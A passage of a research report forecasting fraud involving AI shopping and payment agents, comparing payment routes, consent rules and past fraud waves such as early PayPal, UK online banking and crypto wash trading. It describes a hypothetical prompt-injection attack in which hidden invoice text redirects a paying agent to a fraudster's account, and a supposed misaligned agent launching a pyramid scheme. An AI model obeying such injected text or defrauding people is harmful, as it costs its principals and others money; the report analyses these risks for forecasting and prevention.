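# Forecasting fraud by and against AI agents from earlier fraud waves

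## How AI agents pay, and where the rules leave gaps

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out a task in several steps, with little or no human approval of each step. In 2026 several large companies, including OpenAI and Meta, released agents that shop and pay for consumers. An agent's principal is the person or firm it acts for. Lawmakers wrote most payment rules for human payers, so agent payments fall partly into a regulatory gap, meaning a type of transaction that existing rules do not cover, cover unclearly, or cover without enforcement. One way to forecast the fraud that may grow there is to study earlier markets that also developed faster than the rules for them, such as early online banking, public sales of new digital tokens from 2016 to 2018, and the trade in NFTs (tokens that record ownership of a digital item).

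### One purchase, start to finish

Suppose a woman in Ohio asks her "dot" for a pair of running shoes under $120. A dot is a personal agent inside ChatGPT, OpenAI's assistant. In November 2026, OpenAI began to let dots pay through a feature called ChatGPT Wallet, where she has stored a card. The dot searches, compares prices and fills a basket on a shoe shop's website.

Before any money moves, the user checks the items and total, picks a card, and approves the purchase with a face scan or fingerprint, according to *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (Pogorelec, 2026). Her approval prompts the card network (Visa, Mastercard or American Express) to create a token, which stands in for her card number and has its own expiry date and security code. The token goes into the shop's normal checkout. The shop's payment provider, such as Stripe or Adyen, sends the request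 over the network to the bank that issued her card. If the bank approves the request, the real card is charged. Settlement, the movement of funds to the shop, comes later and commonly takes one to three business days for cards, according to *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

Under an arrangement that Quartz (2026) reported, OpenAI runs the agent that browses and buys, while Visa handles authorisation and watches transactions for fraud. Users can cap spending, restrict the types of shop, and require sign-off before certain purchases. Neither the agent nor the shop holds the real card number, so a thief who breaks into either cannot steal it there.

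Retailers have tuned their defences to stop automated checkout, and now they must tell wanted bots from unwanted ones. OpenAI warns that some sites will block its agents by accident and that fraud filters will decline legitimate orders. Steele (2026) notes in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that some retailers ban agents outright. The fingerprint check is also worth watching because OpenAI promises a security check for every purchase in *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), but Steele reports that the company expects users to delegate more over time.

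### Three ways to pay, and which payments come back

The first of the three routes that agents use now is a card stored with an assistant. The wallet above is the tidiest version of this, but many agents open the shop's own web pages, fill in the forms as a person would, and pay. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), which reports data from the fraud-prevention company's network of merchants, separates these agents from those that use a commerce protocol, an agreed format in which the shop hands its checkout to the agent. The share of agent orders on the network that went through shops' own pages rose from 15% in the week of September 7, 2026, to 80% in the week of November 23. In between, Meta introduced its Muse agent, which uses the shops' pages and placed 53% of agent orders in the last week of November. Commerce protocols, which make it easiest for a shop to recognise an agent, therefore lost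 most of their share in under three months.

The bank-login route needs no new technology. The customer gives the agent a username and password, and the agent signs in as the customer. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (October 2026) describes large American banks detecting such agents inside customers' accounts, often in breach of the banks' terms of service. An agent with a full login may be able to do anything the customer can do online, including send transfers, and the password doesn't limit how much it can spend.

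A stablecoin wallet lets an AI agent pay without a bank. A stablecoin is a digital token meant to keep a fixed value, usually one US dollar. Whoever controls the wallet's secret key can send the tokens over a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) notes that anyone can create an account without registration or identification, and that transfers are irreversible. Developers like stablecoins for very small payments because a typical online card fee, 2.9% plus 30 cents, is more than a five-cent charge itself. x402, a protocol that lets software pay for a web resource with a stablecoin transfer, routinely handles such sums.

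What happens when a payment goes wrong depends on the route. A cardholder can dispute a charge, and if the dispute succeeds the card system reverses it, which is a chargeback. ChatGPT Wallet keeps the card's protections for "eligible" disputes, and that adjective matters, since a buyer who approved the order and received what the shop described will usually have no case. A bank transfer is harder to pull back once the money has reached the other account. The victim's hope there is reimbursement, meaning that a bank makes good the loss whether or not anyone recovers the money from the thief. For blockchain payments there is normally neither. Marino and Juels (2026), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*, argue that nobody can halt or reverse the transactions or freeze the accounts, and that control is possible mainly where people swap tokens for ordinary money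 or let a company hold their keys. (For stablecoins this is a little strong. Some issuers can freeze tokens at a given address, though a freeze does not by itself return them to the victim.)

### What counts as fraud

For forecasting purposes, fraud means taking money or some other advantage by deceit, including by posing as someone who has permission to spend. An agent that orders the wrong shoe size has made a mistake, not committed fraud. Its owner may still dispute the charge, so raw counts of disputes will mix errors with fraud.

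The simplest form is theft from the agent's principal. A criminal gets the password, card or wallet key that the agent uses and spends the money directly. Agents give criminals another place to steal these credentials from. A bank password that only one person used to know, for example, is now also held by software the bank has never vetted.

A fraudster can also deceive an agent without breaking into anything. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a December 2026 commentary by Arzu Abbasova for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British think tank, describes a hypothetical case in which a very small business lets an agent settle routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster emails an invoice with hidden text that tells the agent to use new bank details, and the agent pays the fraudster without the owner clicking or seeing anything. This is called prompt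 injection, which means placing text where an AI system will read it so that the system follows the attacker's instructions.

Fake offers and fake activity can fool people as well as software. After the British shoe chain Russell & Bromley went into administration in January 2026 and its website closed, fraudsters set up copycat shops to catch its customers. In June a scam-checking service, Ask Silver, reported that ChatGPT was including some of the copycats in its answers to shopping questions. Unlike the invoice, this is a real case, but ChatGPT only recommended the shops and the customer still had to make the payment. Fake activity can make fake offers more convincing. A seller can trade with itself to make a market look busy (wash trading) or run many accounts that pose as independent people or agents (Sybil accounts). Both also distort the fraud rate, which is fraud divided by the size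 of the market, because invented trades make the market look larger than it is.

The last category is cheating by the agent itself. Marino and Juels imagine an agent that has a cryptocurrency wallet, is told to increase its holdings, and decides to launch a pyramid scheme. They separate three sources of harm: error, misuse by a malicious person, and misalignment, in which the system pursues something its makers or users did not intend. Only misalignment belongs in this category, because a criminal who uses an agent as a tool is committing one of the other frauds. It is less clear whether the agent's own scheme legally counts as fraud, since there may be no dishonest person behind it, but the people who lose money to it are just as badly off.

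### Authorised and unauthorised payments

Payment law classifies losses by whether the payer consented. Under the United Kingdom's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it. If a stranger uses a stolen password to make a payment, it is unauthorised and the bank must refund it promptly. If a fraudster tricks the payer into sending the money, the payment is authorised and the loss is called authorised push payment (APP) fraud. Since October 2024, British rules have also required reimbursement for many consumers, charities and very small firms that fall victim to APP fraud.

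When a criminal deceives an agent that pays invoices, the payment is hard to classify as either authorised or unauthorised. A payer can consent in advance without approving each transaction, so the bank can argue that the owner authorised the payment by switching on the agent. The owner can answer that permission to settle invoices does not include permission to follow instructions that a criminal hid inside one. Abbasova attributes the difficulty to the scope of the consent. Authority to pay known suppliers at verified bank details is much narrower than discretion to choose recipients, and the rules do not make clear which of these a customer grants by setting up an agent.

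The APP route has a different obstacle: its definition refers to a fraudster who acts to "manipulate, deceive or persuade a consumer", and in the invoice case the fraudster manipulated software. Deceiving someone's agent could count as deceiving that person, but the rules don't settle this. RUSI describes such a payment as too "authorised" for one protection and "not sufficiently human-led" for the other.

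The problem grows as users delegate more to agents. In the running-shoe purchase, a person looked at the basket and approved the payment with a fingerprint, so if the shop was fake, a person was deceived and the old categories still apply. Without that final check, the only evidence of consent is what the user told the agent beforehand, so payment companies are interested in mandates, which are signed records of what a principal has allowed an agent to buy or spend.

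### How much agents buy

Most of the larger published figures for late 2026 measure something other than purchases. *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) reports that more than half of Black Friday shoppers used AI to help them choose, but that agents placed only about one order in 6,150. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that AI traffic to American retail sites, measured in visits, grew 91% over a year.

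The John Lewis figure also needs careful reading, because two sources define it differently. RUSI reports that searches from AI agents at the British department store rose from 0.3% to 2.5% in a year. The News International's *UK retailer John Lewis sees 8-fold rise in AI shopping* (September 2026) gives the same two numbers as the share of customers who used AI tools such as ChatGPT to look for products. An agent's search is different from a customer's use of a chatbot, and neither shows that a sale took place.

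Estimates of agents' share of sales vary widely. *美国黑五消费* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu about American Black Friday spending, reports that agents made 0.4% of online transactions by number and 0.2% by value, and attributes the data to Forter. The share by number is about 25 times Manic's. The two percentages are also hard to reconcile with Forter's own finding that an average agent order came to $218, against $98 for a direct purchase. If agents placed 0.4% of orders and each was worth more than twice as much, their share of value should be nearer 0.9%. The two percentages may describe different sets of merchants. Until someone explains the difference, the figures support little more than an estimate of well under 1% of orders.

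The growth of agent purchasing is less uncertain than its current volume. On Forter's network, agents placed 197 times as many orders over the Thanksgiving weekend as in the 2025 peak season. Huxiu rightly cautions that a tiny base, new products and better detection all inflate such multiples. Access is also widening. On December 2, OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* announced dots for Plus subscribers worldwide, including in the UK, and Business Quarter's *British retailers explore AI-powered shopping channels* (2026) lists Tesco, Marks & Spencer, John Lewis and JD Sports among the British launch partners. The wallet, however, started with US subscribers to the more expensive Pro plan.

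Stablecoin payments are numerous but very small. In data collected in August 2026, Jin and colleagues counted 11.64 million x402 payments over 30 days, worth $639,049 in total, or an average of about five and a half cents each. According to Adobe, American shoppers spent that much in a little over two seconds at the Cyber Monday peak. Stablecoins, the payment route with the weakest protection, therefore carry very little money so far. Larger purchases mostly happen at ordinary online shops, where card disputes give buyers some protection.

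The argument for forecasting from earlier fraud waves is that new markets tend to outgrow the rules that protect the people who trade in them. Fraud begins while it is still unclear who must prevent it and who must pay for it. Governments or the companies that bear the losses then introduce controls, and fraud falls relative to the size of the market. Agent payments may follow the same pattern.

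## Choosing the past markets to compare

Reference-class forecasting means estimating how something new will turn out from how similar things turned out before. The forecaster picks a set of past cases (the reference class), records what happened in each, and takes the typical result and the spread as a first estimate. They then adjust this estimate for whatever is special about the new case. For example, a family planning a new kitchen would ask how long their neighbours' kitchens took before looking at their own builder's schedule. The estimate depends heavily on which cases the forecaster picks, and it is easy to pick fraud waves badly.

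### Honest markets are easy to forget

New markets that fill with fraud leave a much longer record than those that stay fairly honest, because journalists write about them, prosecutors bring cases and researchers collect data. Suppose that twenty new ways of trading or paying appeared and that four of them had serious fraud waves. A forecaster who can recall all four but only one of the other sixteen will estimate the share with serious fraud at 80%, when it is actually 20%.

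A forecast by the Fraud Advisory Panel, a British charity, is open to this objection. Professional Security reported that the Panel reviewed twenty years of internet-driven fraud and warned of a new wave built on AI, robotics and big-data analytics. The warning may well prove right, but the Panel already knew that the internet had led to a wave of fraud, so that one case doesn't show how often new technologies do.

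The late 1990s supply a counterexample. Investors poured money into untested American internet firms, and yet, as Povel, Singh and Winton (2007), in *Booms, Busts, and Fraud*, point out, little fraudulent reporting came to light among them. WorldCom, Global Crossing and the other famous scandals of the time were in telecommunications, where investors had been more critical. (Little fraud came to light, which isn't quite the same as little fraud.)

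This report compares online banking and card payments, initial coin offerings (ICOs, the token sales of 2016 to 2018) and NFTs because they all had fraud. They can help a forecaster estimate how fast a fraud wave builds, how large it gets and what ends it, but not how likely one is to happen. Estimating that would require a list of new markets chosen without knowing which had fraud, which would take much more work to compile.

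### Why fraud follows new markets

The simplest account is the economic one in Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974), which assumes that a person commits an offence when its expected utility (roughly, how good the possible outcomes are, weighted by how likely they are) exceeds the utility of spending the same time and money on something else. If Y is the gain, f the penalty and p the chance of conviction, the expected utility is pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y), where U is the value the offender puts on a sum of money.

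For an offender who counts only dollars, a scheme that brings in $1,000 and carries a $5,000 penalty is worth $500 on average at a 10% chance of conviction. At 25%, it loses $250 on average. Unclear rules lower the chance of conviction, p, because police and prosecutors don't know whether they have a case, and a fast-growing market may raise the offender's gain, Y. Becker adds that people with experience of the courts commonly think the chance of conviction deters more than the size of the punishment, so a heavy penalty that nobody enforces wouldn't help much.

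Becker's theory covers all crime and doesn't explain why new markets in particular should be badly defended. Ken Pease, a British criminologist, explains this with a sequence in which a company launches a product without thinking about crime, offenders discover how easy it is to exploit (Pease calls this the crime harvest), and the company then tries to retrofit security.

According to the UK government's *Reducing criminal opportunity*, car thefts started to rise in the 1960s, and steering locks slowed the rise without stopping it. Central locking, alarms and electronic immobilisers arrived in the 1980s and 1990s, but vehicle crime at first rose faster than ever. It began to fall only after 1993, as more of the cars on the road had the new devices. Forecasters should expect a similar delay between the introduction of a payment control and a fall in fraud, because old accounts and software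 stay in use.

The law also takes time to catch up with new crimes. McQuade, in *Technology-enabled Crime, Policing and Security*, sorts crimes by how well people understand them. A "new" crime uses technology in a way investigators don't understand and may break no existing law. As others copy it, it becomes an "adaptive" crime, which the law partly covers. Eventually it becomes an "ordinary" crime, like burglary, with its own statutes, case law and police statistics. McQuade calls the rise and spread of such a crime a technology crime wave.

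McQuade also proposes that the size of a wave equals complexity times intensity times diffusion, divided by the product of recognition and understanding. This formula isn't ready for use in a forecast, because he gives no data for it and suggests measuring intensity partly by media coverage, which would build in the bias toward memorable waves.

The evidence for the copying stage is better. Griffin, Kruger and Mahajan (2024), in *Is Fraud Contagious?*, studied the Paycheck Protection Program (PPP), through which the US government backed forgivable loans to small businesses during the Covid-19 pandemic. They found that suspicious loans clustered in particular places and spread over time between areas with strong social connections, which often used the same online lenders.

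Povel, Singh and Winton focus on the boom instead. In their model, managers seek money from investors for projects that may be good or bad. An investor can trust a firm's public reports, which are unreliable, or pay to check the firm properly. A manager with a bad project can fake a good report. When investors think many projects are bad, they check even the firms with good reports, so faking gains little. When they are fairly optimistic, they accept good reports and check only the firms with bad ones, so faking a report can win funding. When they are extremely optimistic, they fund nearly every firm, and a manager with a bad project gets the money without lying, which may be what happened with the internet firms.

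In this model, fraud peaks late in a boom because investors keep trusting good reports after conditions have worsened and more of the projects are bad. Stricter disclosure rules can also increase fraud, since a report that investors trust more is more worth faking. Because the model describes firms that mislead investors, it fits token sales much better than stolen card numbers.

### Missing rules or a boom?

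If Becker and McQuade are right, fraud should be worst where the law is weakest. In the boom model, fraud can rise and fall while the rules stay the same. The two explanations are usually hard to tell apart in past markets, because new rules tend to follow a crash, and American financial regulators investigate more in recessions than in booms. When fraud drops after a new law, the law, the crash or both may have caused the drop. Comparing firms that faced the same market at the same time under different rules helps separate these effects.

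Cryptocurrency exchanges in 2019 are a close comparison. In *Crypto Wash Trading*, Cong, Li and colleagues (2021) looked for signs of wash trading in about 448 million trades in four major cryptocurrencies from July to early November 2019. They compared three exchanges that held New York's BitLicense, which requires record-keeping, customer identification and routine inspections, with 26 that did not.

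Genuine trades usually follow three patterns. The first digits of trade sizes obey Benford's law, under which about 30% of numbers start with a 1 and fewer than 5% with a 9. People like round amounts, so trades bunch at sizes such as 0.5 bitcoin. Among very large trades, frequency falls steadily as size increases, following a power law. A program that generates fake trades is likely to break at least one of these patterns. The licensed exchanges passed every test for them. The ten best-known unlicensed exchanges failed 20.6% of their tests on average, and the other sixteen failed 61.8%.

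To estimate how much trading was fake, the researchers worked out how much unrounded trading normally went with round trading on the licensed exchanges, and counted any excess elsewhere as fake. By this measure, 77.5% of the volume reported by the unlicensed exchanges was fake. This assumes that the licensed exchanges had no fake trading, but when the researchers tested each of the three against the other two, the excess was under 5%. A second method, using only Benford's law, put fake volume at 16.3% on the unlicensed exchanges and 3.1% on the licensed ones. Cong and colleagues treat this as a lower bound, because the method misses fakes that are spread across all nine first digits. The gap between 16% and 77% is uncomfortably wide, but both methods find far more faking on the unlicensed exchanges than on the licensed ones.

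The groups differed in more than the licence. All three licensed exchanges had been in business for at least five years, while most of the sixteen lesser-known ones dated from 2017 or 2018. Among the unlicensed exchanges, those more than five years old faked 48% of their volume on average and the younger ones 83%. Exchanges with more than ten thousand users faked 61%, and smaller ones 84%. Honest exchanges also have more reason to apply for a New York licence, because they have less to fear from inspectors.

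Cong and colleagues make no causal claim. Supervision may deter faking, or some unseen trait may lead a firm both to behave well and to seek a licence. Coinbase, one of the three licensed firms, later had to pay a fine for wash trading from several years before, which is mild evidence against the idea that the licensed firms had always been honest. With only three licensed firms and no data from before they had licences, we can't tell which explanation is right.

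Fake volume also tended to rise in the week or two after prices went up. The researchers think exchanges were competing for the new customers that rising prices attract. The main comparison site, CoinMarketCap, ranked exchanges almost exactly by reported volume, so an exchange could climb the list by trading with itself. But all 29 exchanges faced the same prices, so prices can't explain the difference between the two groups.

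The American pandemic loans are a useful contrast because no investment boom could explain the fraud. The Paycheck Protection Program (PPP) paid out $793 billion through private lenders between April 2020 and May 2021, without robust checks on applicants. Griffin (2022), in *Testimony by Professor John M. Griffin*, told a congressional subcommittee that 1.41 million of the 11.5 million loans showed signs of misreporting, such as an unregistered business or several loans to one home address. He and his co-authors also found 938 loans for "miscellaneous crop farming" in downtown Chicago, each for $20,000. Some of the flagged borrowers were surely honest, but the measures also miss many kinds of lie.

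At fintech lenders, which lend mainly online, 23% of loans had at least one warning sign, against 12% across the whole programme, according to the McCombs School of Business' *Uncovering COVID-19 Loan Fraud Schemes*. The government took the loss on bad loans, while lenders as a group earned $36.2 billion in fees, according to CFO Dive, so a lender had little reason to turn anyone away. Griffin, Kruger and Mahajan (2023) found in *Did FinTech Lenders Facilitate PPP Fraud?* that suspicious fintech lending in 2021 was four times its level at the start, so haste in the first weeks doesn't explain the problem. Yet Square and Intuit, both fintech lenders, had some of the lowest rates of all, and both already had a large customer base when the programme began.

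So fraud can be widespread without a boom, and lenders under identical rules can have very different amounts of it. This suggests choosing past cases by the conditions a fraudster faces on entering the market: what it costs to enter, who checks for fraud, and who gains from ignoring it. Booms are more useful for estimating when a wave of fraud will peak.

### Five criteria and six markets

Criminologists already score products this way. *Predicting and Preventing the Theft of Electronic Products* (Armitage and Pease, 2007) describes a project that built on a proposal for two checklists, one for how vulnerable a product is to theft and the other for how secure it is. The criteria below do the same for markets.

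Entry is cheap if a fraudster can start, and restart under another name, for very little. Identity checks are weak if nobody confirms who the other party is. Payment is irreversible if the victim has no practical way to get the money back. A market rewards volume if somebody earns more when it looks busier, whether or not the business is honest. Rules are unclear if the market falls into a regulatory gap or if nobody enforces the rules that apply. A score of 0 means the condition was largely absent, 1 that it held in part, and 2 that it held strongly.

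| Market | Cheap entry | Weak identity checks | Irreversible payment | Rewards for volume | Unclear rules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early online banking and card payments | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| ICOs, 2016 to 2018 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| NFTs, 2021 to 2022 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Chinese peer-to-peer lending | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| US pandemic loans through fintech lenders | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
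| US internet company shares, late 1990s | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

Some of these scores are easy to dispute. Online payments get 1 for irreversibility because chargebacks covered only the card half of the market, and 0 for volume rewards because the shops and banks that took more orders also took more of the losses. In Chinese peer-to-peer lending, websites matched small savers with borrowers. For years almost anyone could open such a site, and savers had no equivalent of a chargeback. The pandemic loans get 1 for unclear rules because lying on an application was plainly illegal but rarely punished. By Griffin's count, prosecutors had pursued fewer than one in 10,000 of the suspicious loans. The internet firms score so low because they had to name their directors and file accounts with a regulator.

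A more serious weakness of the table is that whoever fills it in already knows how each market turned out. They may remember identity checks as weak because the market later collapsed. A fairer test would ask people to score markets from descriptions written before any fraud came out. The totals also give every criterion equal weight, only because nobody has measured the right weights, so a 10 doesn't mean twice the fraud of a 5.

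ICOs and NFTs are not independent cases because they relied largely on the same blockchains, drew on many of the same buyers and rose with the same cryptocurrency prices. A forecaster who gives each full weight is partly counting one market twice. This overlap is why early online payments matter, even though they score lowest of the three main cases. They show how fraud develops when victims can often get their money back and intermediaries bear much of the cost.

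### Fraud by number and by value

Past cases are comparable only if the fraud rate is defined the same way in each. It can be the share of payments that are fraudulent or the share of the money paid, and the choice matters a great deal for AI agents, whose payments range from a few cents to a couple of hundred dollars.

In a hypothetical market, agents make 10,000 payments each month, 9,000 of ten cents and 1,000 of $100, for a total of $100,900. In the first month, fraudsters capture 900 of the small payments and five of the large ones. The fraud rate is about 9% by number (905 of 10,000 payments) and about 0.6% by value ($590 of $100,900). In the second month, they capture fifty large payments and no small ones. Fraud has then fallen by more than nine-tenths if measured by number, to 0.5%, but risen more than eightfold if measured by value, to about 5%.

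Fraud rates by number and by value also differ in real markets, though by less. The suspicious pandemic loans made up 12% of all loans by number but, at $64.2 billion, only 8% by value, because they were smaller than the average loan. Total losses can also mislead. If a market grows tenfold while its fraud losses grow fivefold, the share of money lost to fraud halves.

The rate by value is the better main measure for a forecast of losses, since it is closest to what victims, banks and insurers will pay. The rate by number better shows how many people and agents the fraudsters reach. It may also change first, because thieves often test a stolen card or a new trick with a small sum.

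Wash trading can greatly distort either rate. If 77.5% of an exchange's reported trading volume is fake, a theft equal to 0.1% of reported volume is about 0.44% of real volume. A forecaster therefore has to remove the fake trades before comparing fraud rates across markets, but the two estimates of fake trading on the unlicensed crypto exchanges differ almost fivefold.

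## Early online banking and online card payments

Online payments are the oldest of the three main cases. Banks, card companies and shops have recorded their losses for long enough to show fraud rising and then falling relative to the size of the market. None of them gained much by making up payments, although some had reasons to overstate or understate their losses.

### PayPal's first two years

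PayPal, which lets people send money to an email address, launched in October 1999. It paid users $5 to $10 for joining and for referring others, which helped it grow from 12,000 users at the start of 2000 to 2.2 million by the middle of the year. A payment from a credit card usually reached the recipient's balance within seconds. PayPal was liable for the full amount of any later chargeback, even if a thief had already withdrawn the money.

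In its filing to go public, PayPal (2002) reported how much it set aside each quarter for fraud, disputes and failed payments. Dividing those sums by the value of all payments gives a loss rate by value.

| Quarter | Payments ($m) | Set aside for losses ($m) | Loss rate by value |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March 2000 | 46 | 0.01 | 0.03% |
| April to June 2000 | 249 | 2.6 | 1.04% |
| July to September 2000 | 423 | 5.1 | 1.21% |
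| October to December 2000 | 544 | 3.3 | 0.61% |
| January to March 2001 | 643 | 3.1 | 0.48% |
| April to June 2001 | 747 | 2.4 | 0.33% |
| July to September 2001 | 925 | 4.2 | 0.45% |
| October to December 2001 | 1,206 | 5.1 | 0.42% |

The rate peaked within a year of the launch and halved in the following quarter. The first figure may be tiny only because PayPal hadn't yet learned how much to set aside. In dollars, though, the last quarter of 2001 was about as bad as the worst quarter of 2000, because the market had nearly tripled.

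Between July and October 2000, unauthorised use of credit cards cost PayPal $5.7 million before recoveries, 64% of that year's total for this kind of fraud. MasterCard fined the company for excessive chargebacks. Co-founder Max Levchin recalls in STVP's *Coping with Fraud* (2024) that Visa at one point had the right to stop PayPal from taking cards. Sequoia Capital's *PayPal*, an investor's retelling, puts fraud losses at $10 million a month. That is hard to believe, because the filing gives $11.0 million for the whole of 2000.

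PayPal responded by checking that users owned their bank accounts. It deposited two random amounts of 1 to 99 cents and asked the user to type them in. A thief who can't see the account has a one in 9,801 chance of guessing both. Users who hadn't passed this test could send only $250 at first. Software called IGOR looked for suspicious patterns in accounts and payments once money was inside the system. Sequoia also traces CAPTCHA to this crisis. It is a puzzle that people can solve but simple programs can't, which made it harder to open accounts in bulk. CAPTCHA works by keeping programs out, so a shop that wants AI agents as customers can't rely on it.

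Disputes with sellers soon overtook unauthorised card use as the main source of chargebacks. In 2000, chargebacks for unauthorised card use were 0.71% of payments, and chargebacks from disputes with sellers were 0.40%. In the first nine months of 2001, the shares were 0.14% and 0.25%, though late disputes will have pushed both up a little. Checking who owns an account does less to stop a seller who takes the money and never ships the goods than to stop someone using a stolen card.

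In June 2001, PayPal raised the limit for unverified users from $250 to $1,000. The loss rate rose from 0.33% to 0.45% in the next quarter, and PayPal said the higher limit was one reason losses might grow.

### What online shops lost

The longest series for the wider market comes from CyberSource, a payment company now owned by Visa, which asked online merchants each year what share of their revenue they lost to payment fraud. The Green Sheet's *The worldwide fraud web exposed* (2010) reports 3.6% for 2000, 1.8% for 2004, 1.4% for 2008 and 1.2% for 2009. CyberSource's *2011 Online Merchants Made Most Progress Against Fraud in 13 Years* reports 0.9% for 2010 and 1% for 2011, and describes the rise in 2011 as the first since 2004. That implies the rate also rose in 2004, so it was below 1.8% in 2003 and had at least halved since 2000.

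Digital Commerce 360 (2013) reports CyberSource's estimates of fraud losses as $3.7 billion for 2007, $4.0 billion for 2008, $2.7 billion for 2010 and $3.5 billion for 2012. Of these years, losses were highest in 2008, even though the fraud rate merchants reported that year was less than half the rate they had reported in 2000.

In the survey for 2011, the share of orders that were fraudulent fell by a third, to 0.6%, but the share of revenue lost to fraud rose slightly because the average fraudulent order was larger.

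CyberSource sells fraud prevention, so it gains if its survey makes merchants worry about fraud. For the 2013 report, a research firm questioned 312 American and Canadian online retailers on CyberSource's behalf. Shops that had closed because of fraud could not answer, which biases the figures downward. Estimates from around 2000 differ widely. PayPal's filing cites one analyst firm that put online fraud at about 5% of transactions in 1999 and another that found average online chargebacks of 2.64%, while Levchin recalls average losses of about 1%.

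*Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (Anderson, Barton and colleagues, 2012) provides the most careful check of CyberSource's British survey. Merchants in the survey reported losing 1.8% of turnover, mostly to chargebacks, and attributed 32% of that loss to fraud. Fraud losses were therefore about 0.6% of turnover, roughly double the 0.3% that capable online firms expected. The trend in CyberSource's series is more believable than the level of losses it reports, provided that the surveys reached similar merchants each year.

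### British online banking

In online banking fraud, a criminal gets a customer's login details and moves money out of the account. APACS, the British payments industry's trade body, and later Financial Fraud Action UK published figures on the losses.

| Period | Losses (£m) | Accounts or people online |
|---|---|---|
| January to June 2004 | 4.0 | 20.8m accounts |
| January to June 2005 | 14.5 | 24.3m accounts |
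| 2007 | 22.6 | 30.2m accounts |
| 2008 | about 52 | – |
| 2009 | 59.7 | 22m people |
| 2010 | 46.7 | – |
| 2011 | 35.4 | – |
| 2012 | 39.6 | – |
| 2013 | 40.9 | – |
| 2014 | 60.4 | – |

The half-year losses come from Pinsent Masons' *Chip and PIN sends card fraud online in the UK* (2005), which links their growth to the growing number of internet users. That can't be the main reason, because losses more than tripled while the number of internet-linked accounts grew by 17% between the end of 2004 and the end of 2005 (BIS, *Red Book statistical update*, 2009).

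British losses from online banking fraud fell sharply in 2007 even though phishing attacks (fake messages and websites that trick people into giving away their passwords) nearly doubled, according to SPAMfighter's *Phishing Attacks Double But Online Banking Fraud Declines* (2008). Losses then more than doubled in 2008. Britain had introduced Faster Payments, a quicker system for bank transfers, at the end of May that year, and speed helps thieves because banks have less time to stop a transfer. MPA's *2008 fraud figures announced by APACS* (2009) reports that APACS, the trade body, thought the new system was not to blame because losses were about equal in the two halves of 2008. That is reasonable, but the figures cover only the system's first seven months.

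Online banking losses reached £39 million in the first half of 2009. Pinsent Masons (2009) quotes the industry's explanation that criminals had turned to malware on customers' computers because the banks' systems were harder to attack. Virus Bulletin's *Overall fall in fraud, but online banking losses rise* (2010) gives the total for the year as £59.7 million, which implies that losses fell to about £21 million in the second half.

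UK online banking fraud losses fell again in 2010, from £59.7 million to £46.7 million. Action Fraud's *Fraud losses on cards drop* (2011) calls this a 29% drop, but it is 22%. Retail Banker International gives the figures for 2011 and 2012 and blames the small rise in 2012 mainly on fake bank websites. By 2014 losses had passed the 2009 level, and The Global Treasurer's *UK Online Banking Fraud Losses Increase* (2015) describes a shift from attacking payment systems to persuading people to hand over their details. Losses therefore rose in at least two waves, and the second relied more on deceiving customers.

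Losses per user followed much the same pattern as total losses. Apacs (2007) counted 18.1 million people banking online in 2006, and Finextra's *Half of UK net users bank online* gives 22 million for early 2009. Losses per user were between £1.03 and £1.25 in 2007 and about £2.70 in 2009. If the number of users didn't fall after that, losses per user were at most £1.61 in 2011. These figures stand in for the fraud rate by value, which can't be calculated without the total amount customers sent online.

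### From a stolen password to cash

Suppose a thief has the password to an American bank account holding $5,000. The thief may have stolen it by sending the customer a fake bank email that linked to a copy of the bank's website, or by planting malware that recorded what the customer typed. Moving the money straight to the thief's own account would be foolish, because the bank could trace the transfer and reverse it.

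A thief who steals from online bank accounts needs someone else's account to receive the money. The owner of that account, called a money mule, often doesn't know that the work is criminal. *'Money Mules'* (Naraine, 2006) describes advertisements on ordinary job sites for work-from-home jobs such as "private financial receiver", aimed mostly at people in the United States, Britain and Australia.

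The thief logs in as the customer and sends, say, $3,000 to the mule. The mule keeps $300 as pay, withdraws the rest in cash and wires it abroad. When the customer complains, the bank takes $3,000 back from the mule's account and returns it to the customer. It can't reverse the wire, because the mule authorized it. The thief ends up with $2,700, and the mule has lost $2,700.

Two Microsoft researchers, Florêncio and Herley, argue in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (2011) that because American rules guarantee consumers their money back when someone steals their bank password, the thief in practice takes the money from the mule, the person recruited to pass it on. They conclude in *Phishing and Money Mules* (2016) that the supply of mules, rather than the supply of passwords, limits how much thieves can take.

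Softpedia's *Bank Fraudsters Steal from Mules Not Account Holders* reports the researchers' finding that criminals sold logins to accounts holding $5,000 for about $5, which suggests that the money was hard to collect. Anderson and colleagues also cite a 2010 FBI case in which a ring using the Zeus malware tried to steal $220 million and got $70 million. In Britain, the 2007 figures show losses falling while phishing rose sharply, although stronger login checks could also explain the fall.

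The claim that mules bear the loss is weaker. Brian Krebs, a journalist who covers online crime, objected that small and medium-sized firms are the main victims because they are liable for thefts from their own accounts (jabenninghoff, 2012, *On Money Mules and Credential Theft*). A mule who has spent the money or has an empty account can't repay the bank. If mules always covered the loss, British banks would have had few losses to report. None of this undermines the claim that mules are a bottleneck.

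If an AI agent pays by card or bank transfer, a thief who controls it still faces the bottleneck of needing a money mule to make the payment irreversible. A thief who controls an agent's stablecoin wallet does not need a mule for this, because the first transfer is already irreversible, but may still need help turning the tokens into ordinary money without being identified.

### Controls before and after the peak

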